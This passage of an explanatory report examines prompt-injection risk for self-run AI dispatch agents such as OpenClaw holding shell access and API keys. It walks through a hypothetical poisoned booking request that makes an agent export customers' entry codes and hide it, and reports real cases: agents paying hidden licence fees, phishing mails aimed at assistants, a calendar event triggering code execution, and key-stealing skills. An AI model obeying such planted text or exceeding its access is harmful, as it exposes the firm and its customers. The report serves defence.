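# Security risks of shell and API-key access for AI scheduling and dispatch agents in small businesses

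## What a dispatch agent does and what access it is given

A dispatch agent is software that takes bookings for a small firm, assigns technicians or vehicles to them, texts the customers and sends the invoices. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, chooses each step, and ordinary programs carry it out. Such software is useful to plumbing companies, equipment rental yards and delivery services because a small office often has one person to answer the phone, or nobody after hours.

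A dispatch agent needs access to the firm's customer records, calendar and accounts to do its work. Common default settings often also give it a computer on which it can run any program, keys to several of the firm's accounts, and an unrestricted internet connection. Strangers send the agent messages all day, and an instruction hidden in one of them can make the agent use all of this access.

### Scheduling and dispatch in a small firm

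Scheduling means deciding when each job happens, and dispatch means deciding who goes, sending them, and revising the plan when problems come up during the day. When a caller reports a broken boiler, someone at a heating company has to check that the address is inside the service area, judge how urgent the job is, and find a qualified technician who is available and close enough. A rental firm has to find out which excavator is free and which truck can carry it. A delivery firm groups parcels into routes and promises each customer a time window.

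Much of the work in dispatching is revising the schedule. Simpro's *AI Agents for HVAC Businesses* (2026), a guide from a company that sells software to the trades, describes a contractor with 15 technicians and three trucks stuck on a rooftop job running three hours over. The dispatcher has to move six other appointments, call each customer and avoid booking the same truck twice.

Many trade firms keep their customer records, jobs, schedule and invoices in a field service platform such as ServiceTitan, Housecall Pro or Jobber. These platforms have long offered automation that follows a fixed sequence, such as texting a reminder 24 hours before every appointment, whatever else has happened. A chatbot on the firm's website answers a question about opening hours and does nothing further. According to Simpro's comparison, an agent can detect that a job has run long, rearrange the rest of the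 day and text the next customer a new arrival time.

The same guide lists tasks before and after dispatch that agents can take over, including answering the phone, briefing technicians on a customer's history, turning voice notes into job records, drafting quotes and collecting payment. These tasks use different data, so a firm that extends its agent from booking to invoicing also gives it access to more data.

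### How the agent does the work

An agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions through tools. A tool is a function that the software offers to the model, such as searching the customer list, creating a booking or opening a web page. The model only produces text, so to use a tool it writes a request in a set format. The surrounding program, known as the runtime, executes the request and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. ClawDocs, an unofficial documentation site for the agent OpenClaw, describes a runtime that builds a prompt from stored files and the conversation, calls the model, runs any tools the model requests, and repeats these steps until the model gives its answer.

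Suppose a customer texts at seven in the morning that there is no hot water and asks for someone today. The runtime passes the message to the model with the firm's standing instructions. The model requests a search using the customer's phone number, and the result contains an address, the make of the boiler and the code for the building's front door. It then requests the day's schedule, which shows a qualified technician free at eleven, two streets away, and requests the booking. If the platform returns an error because someone in the office took the slot a minute earlier, the model reads the error and requests a different slot. Finally, it requests a text to the customer with the arrival window, and the cycle ends.

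Because nobody wrote that sequence in advance, an agent can cope with a morning that a fixed script could not handle, but the owner cannot list beforehand everything the agent will do. The owner can, however, list what the agent has access to, and a few terms describe that access.

The shell is a computer's command line. A person or an agent can use it to run any program with the rights of the logged-in user. A booking tool only lets an agent make bookings, whereas a shell lets it convert a supplier's price list into a spreadsheet, install software, or delete the folder that holds the price list.

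An API key is a secret string that gives access to an online account. The online service carries out any permitted request that comes with a valid key, whoever sent it. The term here also covers access tokens, which serve the same purpose. Each key has a scope, which is the list of actions and data it permits. One calendar key may allow only reading appointments, while another may also allow creating, moving and deleting them.

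Least privilege is the rule that a program should have only the access its task requires, and only for as long as the task requires it. For example, an agent that only sends reminders needs tomorrow's appointments, the matching phone numbers and a way to send texts, but not permission to refund payments.

### OpenClaw

OpenClaw is a free, open-source agent that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published in November 2025. It is self-run, meaning that the firm or its contractor installs and configures it, whereas a software vendor operates the agents built into its own platform. According to Forrester's *Ready For OpenClaw To Pry Into Your Environment And Grip Your Data*, the program runs on the owner's own hardware or a rented server, connects to chat services such as WhatsApp, Slack and Microsoft Teams, forwards instructions to a language model, and acts on them with access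 to files, commands and a browser.

The Forrester analyst also listed what early users liked. They could talk to one assistant from any chat app, and it remembered earlier projects and preferences. It could send a morning briefing or watch an inbox overnight without being prompted. Many users bought a Mac mini, a small desktop computer, to keep it running around the clock. These features suit the owner of a trade business, who can text instructions from a van and leave the agent running after the office closes.

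Krebs on Security (2026) reported in March that agents of this kind were gaining popularity with developers and IT workers, who can at least read a settings file. By December, Foroudian's *OpenClaw open-source AI agent platform* was presenting OpenClaw to readers of a small-business magazine. Excitement about it had cooled in the meantime. TechSpot reported in August that rivals such as ChatGPT Work and Claude Cowork had copied the design, and that the remaining OpenClaw users mostly used it for narrow recurring chores such as monitoring an inbox. It is still a useful case because its makers document its settings, and their reasons for them, in unusual detail.

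Two of those settings directly affect dispatch. According to OpenClaw's security guide as of May 2026, the agent runs shell commands on its host computer without asking for approval unless the owner tightens the setting. The guide calls this default "intentional UX", meaning a deliberate user-experience choice. According to the guide, the owner also has to switch on the sandbox, which limits the files, programs and connections a process can reach. TechSpot reported that version 2.0, released on 30 August 2026, kept the sandbox off by default.

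The defaults make more sense for the guide's intended user, one trusted person with a personal assistant. An unknown sender receives a pairing code, and the agent ignores the message until the owner approves the sender. A plumbing company cannot run a customer line that way because all its new customers are unknown senders. It has to open the channel to everyone or feed in customers' messages through email and web forms. The guide warns that when several people can message an agent with tools, each of them can direct it using the same permissions. A firm that puts OpenClaw on its booking line with the defaults intact therefore lets strangers direct an agent whose permissions were meant for one trusted user.

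*Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) traces the danger in such agents to a combination of four properties, each of which developers could manage on its own. The agents take in untrusted content, continue tasks on their own, accept third-party extensions, and often run with access to files, credentials and the operating system. The paper proposes a design framework and reports no tests, so it does not measure how often the combination causes harm. It does explain why dispatch is an awkward use for this software. A personal assistant could in principle read only its owner's messages, but a dispatch agent has to read messages from outsiders.

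### A published dispatch skill

OpenClaw does not come with heating or plumbing knowledge. An owner can add it by installing a skill, an add-on, often written by a third party, that gives an agent new instructions or code. One example is *HVAC Dispatch* (heating, ventilation and air conditioning), which an owner can install with one typed command from ClawHub, a public directory of OpenClaw add-ons. The agent then answers calls and texts at any hour, separates emergencies from routine maintenance, checks whether the caller's zip code is in the service area, and books the job directly into ServiceTitan, Housecall Pro or Jobber.

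Setup requires four sets of credentials: one for ServiceTitan, Housecall Pro or Google Calendar; one for a speech-generation API (the listing recommends ElevenLabs); one for the agent's language model; and one for an account that can send texts.

The skill relies on a component named ThumbGate to block certain actions. Its four critical rules are these:

- no booking for a zip code outside the approved area;
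- no exact price for a repair, only the standard call-out or diagnostic fee;
- no automated booking when a message contains "flood", "leak", "spark" or "smoke", which sends the customer to a person on call;
- no finished ticket without a phone number and an address.

These rules sensibly guard against wasted journeys, quotes the firm cannot honour and delays in handling emergencies, although a customer who writes "burst pipe" uses none of the four trigger words. None of the rules covers the shell, the keys or the internet addresses that the agent may contact. ClawHub shows a "Pass" for the skill's audits, but the owner's settings determine the agent's wider permissions, even if the skill itself has no faults.

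### The example firm

The example firm in the rest of this report is an invented heating and plumbing company with eight technicians. The firm runs its own agent on an office computer, where it handles requests that arrive by web form, email, text, voicemail transcript and calendar invitation. Anyone who knows the firm's phone number, email address or website can get text to the agent through at least one of these channels.

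The agent holds the following access.

| Access | What dispatch work uses it for |
|---|---|
| Shell on the office computer | Converting files, running small scripts, odd jobs |
| Open internet connection | Reaching the firm's online accounts and the model; looking up parts and addresses |
| Key to the field service platform | Finding customers, booking jobs, assigning technicians, preparing invoices |
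| Key to the calendar | Checking technicians' hours and days off |
| Key to the text-messaging service | Confirmations and arrival times |
| Key to the payments service | Payment links, checking whether a customer has paid |
| Key to the model provider | Running the language model, which the provider bills to the firm |

The five API keys are stored in a plain-text file on the same computer, where any program running under the same login can read them. The field service platform holds 3,000 customer records with addresses and entry codes, which open a lobby door or key safe to let a technician in while the customer is at work. If the codes leak, the firm has to ask every affected customer to change theirs, and until a customer does, anyone with the leaked records has both the address and a working code.

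The hot-water booking described earlier needed the platform, the text-messaging service, the model and a connection to all three. The agent didn't use the shell or the payments key for the booking, but it had access to both throughout, including when it read a message from outside.

### Why owners grant broad access

Broad access is quicker to set up because a key with full rights works on the first attempt. For a narrow key, the owner has to open the platform's settings, work out which permissions a booking uses, and return to add any missing permission when a step fails.

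OpenClaw's developers have worked to shorten setup further. The version 2.0 announcement, *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally* (2026), explains that a first installation now begins with whatever is already on the computer, including AI subscriptions and API keys, and that much of the configuration has moved out of the initial setup so that people can finish it later by talking to the agent. *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* (Pogorelec, 2026) adds that the installer scans the machine for these sign-ins and keys and confirms that the chosen one can answer a request before saving it. The scan looks for access to language models, so it does not by itself collect the key to a payments account. The installer also blocks a network installation that would leave OpenClaw reachable without a login. Still, an owner can now have a working agent before making most of the decisions about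 what it may do.

Tasks also vary and tend to grow in scope. The announcement's examples start with an agent that watches one inbox for emails from a school, and move on to one that finds a receipt in the owner's email and sends the answer to a relative. The example firm might want appointments moved on Monday, photographs resized for an insurer on Wednesday and a list of unpaid invoices on Friday. Shell access lets the agent handle requests that nobody foresaw, so it is hard to give up. In an interview with Fortune (2026), the researcher Shea-Blymyer said the fundamental tension in such systems is that each addition to their access makes them both more interesting and more dangerous.

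OpenClaw's security guide, by contrast, advises owners to begin with the least access that works and widen it as they gain confidence. It also includes a stricter configuration that turns off shell commands and file tools, but the owner has to know it exists and copy it into a settings file. Simpro similarly recommends starting with one workflow and measuring it for 30 to 60 days before adding another, though its reasons concern business results, not security.

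In many small firms, it is nobody's job to act on such advice. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce Foundation (2026) commissioned an Ipsos poll of small businesses in May and June. It concluded that employers and employees often shape the use of AI at the same time, and that responsibility for it may still be unsettled in many of these firms. This evidence is indirect, because it concerns AI adoption in general rather than the management of keys. The OECD (2026) surveyed small and medium-sized firms and found that lack of time, maintenance costs and skill gaps hold back their use of digital tools. Narrowing a key's scope also takes time and skill, without bringing in bookings.

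### How many firms use such software

The best figures cover AI of every kind, not only dispatch agents. In surveys from December 2025 to early May 2026, between 17 and 20 percent of American businesses reported using AI in the previous two weeks, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The share was below 20 percent among firms with four or fewer employees and 37 percent among those with at least 250. Use grew over those months in firms with 20 or more employees and did not change significantly in smaller ones. *AI adoption by firm size* (Poleg, 2026) charts Census data up to 9 August, in which the share among the smallest firms was still roughly one fifth.

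Firms that use AI mostly use it for work other than scheduling. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, reports that 57 percent of businesses using AI do so in three or fewer business functions, most commonly sales and marketing, and that 66 percent use it only to augment tasks. It also reports that workers use AI in some firms that have not formally adopted it, so an owner may not know every tool that handles the firm's data.

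The Census question about "any business function" can cover a chatbot that drafts advertisements as well as an agent that books jobs. The share of very small American firms with any dispatch agent is therefore below one fifth, probably far below, and the share whose agent also has shell access is smaller still. The OECD survey of more than 2,000 firms in 12 countries, which was not a representative sample, is consistent with this. Most of the firms used off-the-shelf products, and some were experimenting with more tailored applications, including agents.

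## How a message from outside becomes an instruction

Prompt injection is text in material an agent reads, written so that the model follows the instruction it carries, called a poisoned instruction. The attacker needs only a way to put text in front of the agent, not a password or access to the firm's computer.

### One stream of text

At each step, the runtime gives the model a text containing the firm's standing instructions (often called the system prompt), a description of each tool, the conversation so far and the results of earlier tool requests. The customer's message is part of the same text. The model processes all of it as one sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and uses that sequence to predict the next token.

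The runtime marks where one passage ends and another begins, and developers train their models to give the firm's instructions priority over text from elsewhere. But the markers are tokens, like the text they separate. They make the model less likely to obey an instruction in the customer's message, but they don't rule it out.

Ordinary software keeps commands and data apart. If someone types "cancel all of tomorrow's jobs" into the notes box of a conventional booking form, the program stores the words as a note. A dispatch agent, however, is useful because it acts on customers' messages, such as "please come after four" or "cancel Thursday, it's working again". The model therefore has to judge which requests a customer is entitled to make, and a skilfully worded message can mislead it.

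Loop & Retry's *How indirect prompt injection actually happens* (2026) divides an attack into four stages: placement, retrieval, interpretation and execution. In its example, a company's agent sorts support tickets and can issue refunds. To attack it, a customer only has to fill in a web form with an ordinary complaint and one extra sentence asking for a full refund and for silence about the note. The customer can hide the sentence below some blank lines or, in an HTML email, shrink it to size zero. The agent opens the ticket, the model treats the sentence as part of its task, and the runtime issues the refund.

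Researchers call an attack indirect prompt injection when the attacker plants instructions in material that the agent retrieves, and direct injection when the attacker types them to the model in the conversation. The two overlap on a booking line, where a customer's text message is both material for the job and part of the conversation.

### Who can write to each channel

The example firm's five channels differ in who can write to them and in how easily the office can miss what arrives.

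| Channel | Who can put text there | Why the office may not notice it |
|---|---|---|
| Web form | Anyone who finds the website | The text can sit far down in a long notes box |
| Email | Anyone who has the address | Formatting can make text invisible; attachments and quoted threads can hold more |
| Text message | Anyone who has the number | The agent may reply before anyone in the office looks |
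| Voicemail transcript | Anyone who calls | Staff rarely play back a message that the agent has already dealt with |
| Calendar invitation | Anyone who can email an invitation, if the calendar adds them automatically | The description stays closed until someone opens the event |

Even if a firm could restrict its agent to approved senders, it would gain only limited protection, because a criminal who takes over a regular customer's mailbox can write from that customer's address.

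Outside text also reaches the agent indirectly. When the agent looks up a customer in the field service platform, the result includes notes that the customer typed into an earlier booking. When it looks up a part, it reads a web page that a stranger wrote, and a supplier's price list may contain instructions as well as prices. The customer notes are the easiest of these to overlook because they come from the firm's own system. A poisoned note that had no effect in March is still there in October, when the agent may read it during a different task or with a different model. The next section describes a calendar event that led an agent to run code.

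### The poisoned booking request

Suppose the example firm receives a request through its web form. The request gives a name, an address inside the service area and a plausible fault, a boiler that keeps losing pressure. The notes box also contains a paragraph meant for the agent. This paragraph is worded as a routine booking step and instructs the agent to send the firm's customer list to an outside address before confirming the appointment.

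If the model follows the paragraph, it first requests the customer records from the platform. The key permits this because the agent needs to search those records all day. The platform returns 3,000 names and addresses with their entry codes. The model then requests a transfer to the outside address, and the shell and open internet connection make the transfer possible. Finally, it books the boiler visit and texts the sender an arrival window. In the morning the office finds a normal job in the schedule. No program has malfunctioned, and the platform has recorded only valid requests made with a valid key.

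The attacker doesn't need to have singled out this firm. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its safety report on the model Claude Fable 5.1, gives the example of an email with hidden instructions for an agent to forward a month of internal messages. The attacker can send that email to a thousand inboxes with no extra effort. The attacker can do the same with booking requests, since most heating companies have a form with a notes box.

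### Attacks already in use

Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes live websites that the security company found. One posed as documentation for a Python package and used keywords to rank higher in search results. The attacker used text on the page to tell visiting agents that a $3 licence key would clear an error. This text was off-screen, where a person would not see it, and the attacker repeated the offer in the structured data that search engines read.

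Zscaler then built an agent with a web browser and a payment tool, set no spending limit, and ran it with 26 different models in a sandbox with no real money. Four models made the payment: Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, Llama 3.2 90B Vision Instruct, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. This test is weaker evidence than a real theft because the page was real but the agent was not in actual use. The page also offered payment in cryptocurrency, and the attacker's wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than the page requested. Amit Banker of Zscaler told SC Media that the attackers may have chosen sums of one to five dollars to avoid fraud alerts and stay within the spending limits that owners set for their agents.

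A second site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and contained hidden instructions for models to rank it as the genuine site. When Zscaler supplied the real site for comparison, none of the 26 models accepted the fake. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it appeared among other sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so when the fake was its only source. The example firm can therefore give its agent the web addresses of its regular suppliers, so that the agent does not have to search for them.

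Attackers have also put hidden text in email. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in October that the security firm Barracuda had found messages designed to manipulate both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant. Later that month another firm, Sublime Security, observed fake invoices for about $88,000, most of them addressed to financial controllers. According to *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026), the human reader saw a familiar fraud, a supposed message from the company's own chief executive and a discount about to expire. An agent could also read an instruction in white, one-pixel type, encoded in characters that most programs do not display. The example firm's agent prepares invoices and reads the office inbox, so it is a natural target for such a message.

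### How often attacks succeed in tests

The most detailed figures come from public contests run by Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses one in which 464 people made 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models. An attack generally counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final reply gave no sign of it, as in the poisoned booking request. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, with success rates ranging from 0.5 percent of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

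Dispatch most resembles the contest's tool-use scenarios, in which the organisers placed the attack in fields such as "message" or "review" within a tool's result. These scenarios had the highest attack success rate, 4.82 percent, compared with 2.51 percent for coding. Unlike a stranger writing to a heating company, participants could read the agent's conversation up to that point, knew exactly which action to trigger, and could watch the result and try again. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for attacks limited to a single exchange, not as an estimate of how often real attacks succeed.

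Developers have since replaced most of those models, and Gray Swan has repeated the contest. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists further rounds up to August 2026 and a three-week contest with large prizes for breaking agents in their production form. Gray Swan also turns successful attacks into a fixed benchmark. The version that Anthropic reported in September contains 1,804 attacks that had worked on several models, spread across 37 scenarios. Against Claude Fable 5.1, an attacker succeeded 0.1 percent of the time with one attempt and 1.0 percent within 15 attempts. No attack succeeded in the tool-use scenarios. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 9.2 percent of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer, and between 24 and 53 percent of the time against most of the others.

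Other tests give worse results for models of the same generation. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* inserts attacks into long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and makes five attempts at each case. Attacks succeeded in 2.4 percent of cases against Gemini 4 Carbon, 7.6 percent against GPT-6 Astra and 10.0 percent against Claude Fable 5.2, the successor to the model in Anthropic's report. The rate was 50.0 percent for Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights anyone can download, and 91.4 percent for Grok 4.5. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks and so gains from alarming results, just as Anthropic gains from reassuring ones. The tests also differ because PromptArmor generated its attacks from methods its own researchers had found in use. The ranking of models within one test is therefore more informative than any single percentage.

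OpenAI gave GPT-6 Sol a robustness score of 99.99 percent against direct injection attacks but 97.13 percent against indirect ones, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026).

An attack can also disrupt the agent's ordinary work. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark that covers older and smaller models as well as recent ones, attacks compromised the agent in 19.6 percent of attack runs on average. With an injection present, GPT-4o-mini completed 62.6 percent of its legitimate tasks, down from 77.5 percent. For the example firm, a similar failure might mean a missed booking or a technician sent to the wrong address.

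### What repeated attempts do to a small rate

A low success rate protects a firm less well against many attacks than against one. If each attack succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

The term (1 − p)^n is the chance that every attempt fails. With a success rate of 1 percent and 300 attempts, it is 0.99^300, or about 0.05, so the chance that at least one attempt gets through is about 95 percent. With a success rate of 0.1 percent, that chance is about 26 percent.

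Here n counts only attacks, so 300 honest bookings add nothing to the risk. A single small firm may see very few attacks in a year. But if an attacker sends one poisoned request to each of a thousand firms, at a success rate of 0.1 percent, the formula gives a 63 percent chance that at least one firm's agent complies.

Published measurements don't fit the assumption that attempts are independent. In July, Anthropic reported results for GPT-5.6 Sol on an earlier version of the Gray Swan benchmark. Attacks succeeded 3.1 percent of the time with one attempt and 20.0 percent within 15, whereas independent attempts would have produced about 38 percent. VentureBeat drew a more extreme case from Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 as an agent that operates a computer through its screen. A single attack succeeded 17.8 percent of the time, so by the formula at least one of 200 attempts was practically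 certain to succeed. The measured rate for 200 attempts was 78.6 percent, or 57.1 percent with safeguards on.

The formula overestimates the risk because some situations are much easier to attack than others. If one agent in 100 obeys every attack and the other 99 obey none, the average success rate is 1 percent, but 300 attempts against each agent still compromise only one of them. A firm with one of the resistant agents is safer than the formula predicts, but its owner has no simple way to find out whether the agent is resistant.

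Attempts are also not independent in other ways that help the attacker. Attackers learn from failures, so a later attempt may have a better chance than the first. They can also practise on a copy, since anyone can install OpenClaw with a published dispatch skill and connect it to the same model. The firm then receives only the finished message. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful contest attacks on the models each had originally broken, at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models, even though those were among the hardest to break. An office can lower the attacker's chances by noticing a strange message and blocking its sender, provided that someone reads the messages.

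### What training, filters and warnings gain

Developers have good evidence that newer models resist injection far better than older ones. In Anthropic's July tests, an attacker's chance of success within 15 attempts was 2.0 percent against Claude Opus 5, down from 5.5 percent against its predecessor, Opus 4.8. In a separate test of agents that use a web browser, the share of successful attacks fell from 31.5 to 3.7 percent without safeguards. With the company's filters on, no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports this last result but also recalls OpenAI's admission that the problem may never be fully solved. Grok also improved in PromptArmor's test, where the rate of successful attacks fell from 91.4 percent for version 4.5 to 33.3 percent for version 4.7.

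A more capable model does not automatically bring these gains. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak and statistically insignificant relationship between a model's score on a scientific reasoning test and its resistance to attack. The developer's training method appeared to matter more. SecAlign-70B, which Meta had trained specifically to resist injection, was still easier to break in their contest than the Claude and GPT models.

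Fixed collections of attacks also make a model look more secure than it is, because real attackers change their methods when one fails. To test models against attacks that adapt, Gray Swan built Shade, an automated attacker that improves through practice. Shade trained on 40 coding scenarios and then made 200 attempts at each of the same 40. Anthropic's September report gives results for the original Shade and a stronger version trained for longer on more varied attacks.

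| Test | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks, one attempt | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Fixed attacks, within 15 attempts | 1.0% | 4.8% |
| Original Shade, share of attempts | 9.26% | 2.68% |
| Stronger Shade, share of attempts | 56.87% | 90.93% |
| Stronger Shade, with a filter on incoming text | 12.80% | 18.21% |

Anthropic regards the stronger Shade as a stress test rather than a forecast, because few real attackers can practise on the exact task they will face. The tasks also involved programming rather than booking. Even so, Opus 5 appears to resist nearly all attacks in the first row and almost none in the fourth, so a low score against known attacks is weak evidence of how it would fare against a determined attacker.

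Anthropic's safeguards against misuse divert some Fable 5.1 requests, mostly ones that look like hacking, to the older Opus 4.8. In the test with the stronger Shade, every successful attack on Fable 5.1 involved a response from Opus 4.8, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a success. Diversions were common in coding and rare in tool use. An owner whose agent runs shell commands may therefore sometimes rely on a weaker model than the one in the settings file.

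Filters work outside the model. Anthropic's "probes" inspect the result of a tool request before the model acts on it and flag text that resembles an injected instruction. A second filter checks the action that the model requests and can block it. In September's tests, the combination, called auto mode, reduced the success rate of browser attacks on Fable 5.1 from 2.64 percent to zero. With probes alone, the stronger Shade succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 coding scenarios. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that an outside firm measured a 0.00 percent success rate for attacks against auto mode in Anthropic's coding agent, but that the researcher Johann Rehberger later succeeded in roughly 60 to 80 percent of a small number of targeted attempts.

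Anthropic applies its filtering probes in many of its own products, but a firm that connects a self-run agent to Claude with an API key may not get them. The owner has to check the provider's documentation or look for a filter that works with the agent's runtime.

The simplest defence is a warning in the system prompt, such as an instruction to treat everything in a customer's message as information and never as an instruction. Such text does influence models. Anthropic found that safety instructions in the system prompt improved how Mythos 5.1 (the same model as Fable 5.1, with looser safeguards) handled harmful requests from users, although that is a different problem from injection. But a warning is weak because it reaches the model in the same stream of text as the attack. Some of the most widely effective contest attacks were written as official documents that cancelled earlier rules.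 Others described the conversation as a simulation with its own control panel, and this template, with small changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

The example firm can get most of the benefit of these defences by choosing a model that does well in several independent tests, turning on whatever filters are available and adding the warning. Using a cheaper model with a poor record could multiply the risk many times. These measures don't limit the damage from an attack that succeeds. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that developers also need defences in the system around the model to restrict what an agent can do and keep untrusted text from steering its actions. For the owner, this means deciding what the agent can access on the assumption that it will one day follow a poisoned booking request.

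## What shell access adds, and how to confine it

Shell access lets a poisoned instruction trigger a wider range of actions than anything else the example firm's agent holds, but the owner can confine or remove that access.

### From a fixed function to any command

A fixed function is a tool that performs one kind of action with a set list of inputs. A "create booking" function might accept a customer number, date, time slot and job type. The model supplies these values, and ordinary code checks that the customer exists and the slot is free before writing the booking to the platform. A poisoned instruction can make the model supply false values, which may leave the firm with a bogus appointment. But if the code is sound, no values will make the function open a file or install a program.

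A shell command is free text, and the operating system checks only whether the logged-in user has permission to run it. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contrasts function calls, which can do only what the surrounding application exposes, with skills, whose scripts run on the user's machine with the user's full permissions.

On the office computer, those rights cover every file the user can open, including the one with the five API keys. Once a command has sent that file to an attacker, the attacker can use the keys from any computer without the agent.

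Filters on the model's input and requests have no effect on a program once the agent has installed and started it.

A shell command can make changes that outlast the conversation, such as scheduling a program to run every night. Deleting the poisoned booking or switching to a better model does not remove that program. OpenClaw's own scheduling tool carries a similar risk even without a shell. OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions* warns that scheduled jobs keep running after the original chat ends, and advises owners to deny this tool to any agent that handles untrusted content.

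Turning off an agent's other tools does not make its shell safe. Even if an owner blocks the file-writing tools, the agent can still create, edit and delete files through shell commands, as the third-party guide OpenClaw Playbook points out.

### The calendar event that ran code

*Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*, published by the browser security company LayerX in February 2026, describes how a calendar event led Claude Desktop, Anthropic's AI assistant app, to run code on its user's computer. The app's extensions connect the model to other software, and a user can install one with a single click. Unlike browser add-ons, which run inside the browser's sandbox, these extensions ran without a sandbox and had full access to the computer.

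The attack required the user to have connected Google Calendar to Claude and installed an extension that can run commands, such as Desktop Commander. The calendar also had to include an event whose description contained instructions to download and run some code. Finally, the user had to make a request that led Claude to read the calendar. LayerX's researchers asked it to check the latest events and "take care of it".

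A human assistant would probably have taken that as a request to sort out clashing appointments. Claude read the event, treated its description as instructions, and passed them to the extension, which ran the code. The researchers had not hidden or disguised the text. LayerX calls the attack "zero-click" because the user neither opened the event nor approved the command. Both tools worked as designed, and the danger came from connecting them to the same model.

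LayerX said the flaw affected more than 10,000 users and 50 extensions. These figures describe potential exposure, not victims, and LayerX did not report how many of those users had both a calendar connection and an extension that runs commands. LayerX itself rated the flaw's severity 10 out of 10. Its demonstration shows that the attack was possible but provides no success rate, and newer models resist injection better.

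Anthropic declined to change the design, telling LayerX that the problem "falls outside our current threat model", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*. It described the extension system as a local development tool whose users choose what to install and permit. A spokesperson added that the attack worked only if the user had deliberately installed these tools and allowed them to run without prompts. Anthropic recommended the same caution as with any third-party software.

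LayerX objected that calendar data should never reach a command-running tool without the user's explicit, informed consent. Someone who installs a calendar connection for appointments and a command tool for programming has agreed to each use, but probably hasn't considered that a calendar event could determine which commands run. As of February 2026, Anthropic left it to the user to prevent that combination.

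The example firm has the same combination. Outsiders can send it calendar invitations, and under OpenClaw's defaults its agent runs commands without asking. The agent doesn't even need a vague request from the owner, because it has standing instructions to deal with whatever arrives.

### Malicious skills

An attacker can also get these rights by publishing a malicious skill and waiting for someone to install it. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, warns that such a skill, once installed, has complete control over the agent's identity, including accounts the agent is already logged in to.

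The security company Koi made the first large count of malicious skills, examining all 2,857 then on ClawHub. Koi's *ClawHavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting* (2026) reports that 341, or 12 percent, were malicious, and that 335 of those appeared to belong to one campaign. Most of the malicious skills included instructions to install a "prerequisite" that stole passwords and keys. Seventeen posed as tools for Google Workspace, including its calendar, which a dispatch firm might well want. Another, disguised as a weather tool, read the file where the agent kept its keys and sent the contents to an outside address. By 16 February, Koi had found 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700.

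A few publishers accounted for most of these uploads. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes an analysis that traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had contributed 677. Publishing a skill required only one instruction file and an account more than a week old. In *MalSkillBench*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) collected 703 malicious skills from public sources and found that 86.3 percent used the fake-prerequisite method and 81 percent came from two accounts. The totals therefore depend heavily on how often a few people uploaded copies.

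Later counts found much lower shares. Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *ClawHub Security Signals*, released data on 67,453 skills as they stood on 31 May. ClawHub's automated review had rated 206 of them malicious, about 0.3 percent, and another 25,504 suspicious. Liu and colleagues confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380 in two other directories by running suspicious ones in isolated containers. These figures do not establish that the danger fell after February, because the directories and methods differed and Koi had reported the malicious skills it found so that they could be removed. Koc and colleagues also caution that their labels are automated verdicts, not an estimate of how common malicious skills are.

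Scanning removes some of the risk. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, had two reviewers judge 180 skills and compared their judgments with the results from ClawHub's three scanners. The scanners caught between 22 and 61 percent of the skills the reviewers thought needed a closer look. The reviewers would have flagged about 24 percent of the skills that no scanner had flagged. A flag meant a concern worth checking, not proof of malice, and the sample came from only 276 skills whose files the researchers could match exactly. Still, a "Pass" like the one on the *HVAC Dispatch* listing is weak evidence of safety. Other users' opinions seldom help, since 78 percent of the skills in the directory had neither a star nor a comment.

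The example firm can lower this risk by installing very few skills, reading each one's instructions first, and rejecting any that requires a separate download. The owner may not be able to tell whether a script is safe, so the risk also depends on what a bad skill could reach once installed.

### Separate accounts and computers

The cheapest way to confine an agent is to run it under its own user account, without administrator rights, on the office computer. The operating system can then keep the agent out of the owner's documents, saved passwords and bookkeeping files. Setup is quick, but staff then have to put any file the agent needs in a shared folder.

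A dedicated computer separates the two more thoroughly, but the business has to buy and update another machine. According to TechRadar's *Here are the OpenClaw security risks you should know about*, Microsoft recommends a dedicated machine or an isolated container for such agents. The Dutch data protection authority went further and advised organisations not to use experimental agents like OpenClaw on systems that handle sensitive data.

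Both arrangements protect only what is kept outside them. If the owner moves the key file to the new computer along with the agent, the agent can use the shell to read the keys there just as easily.

### Containers and virtual machines

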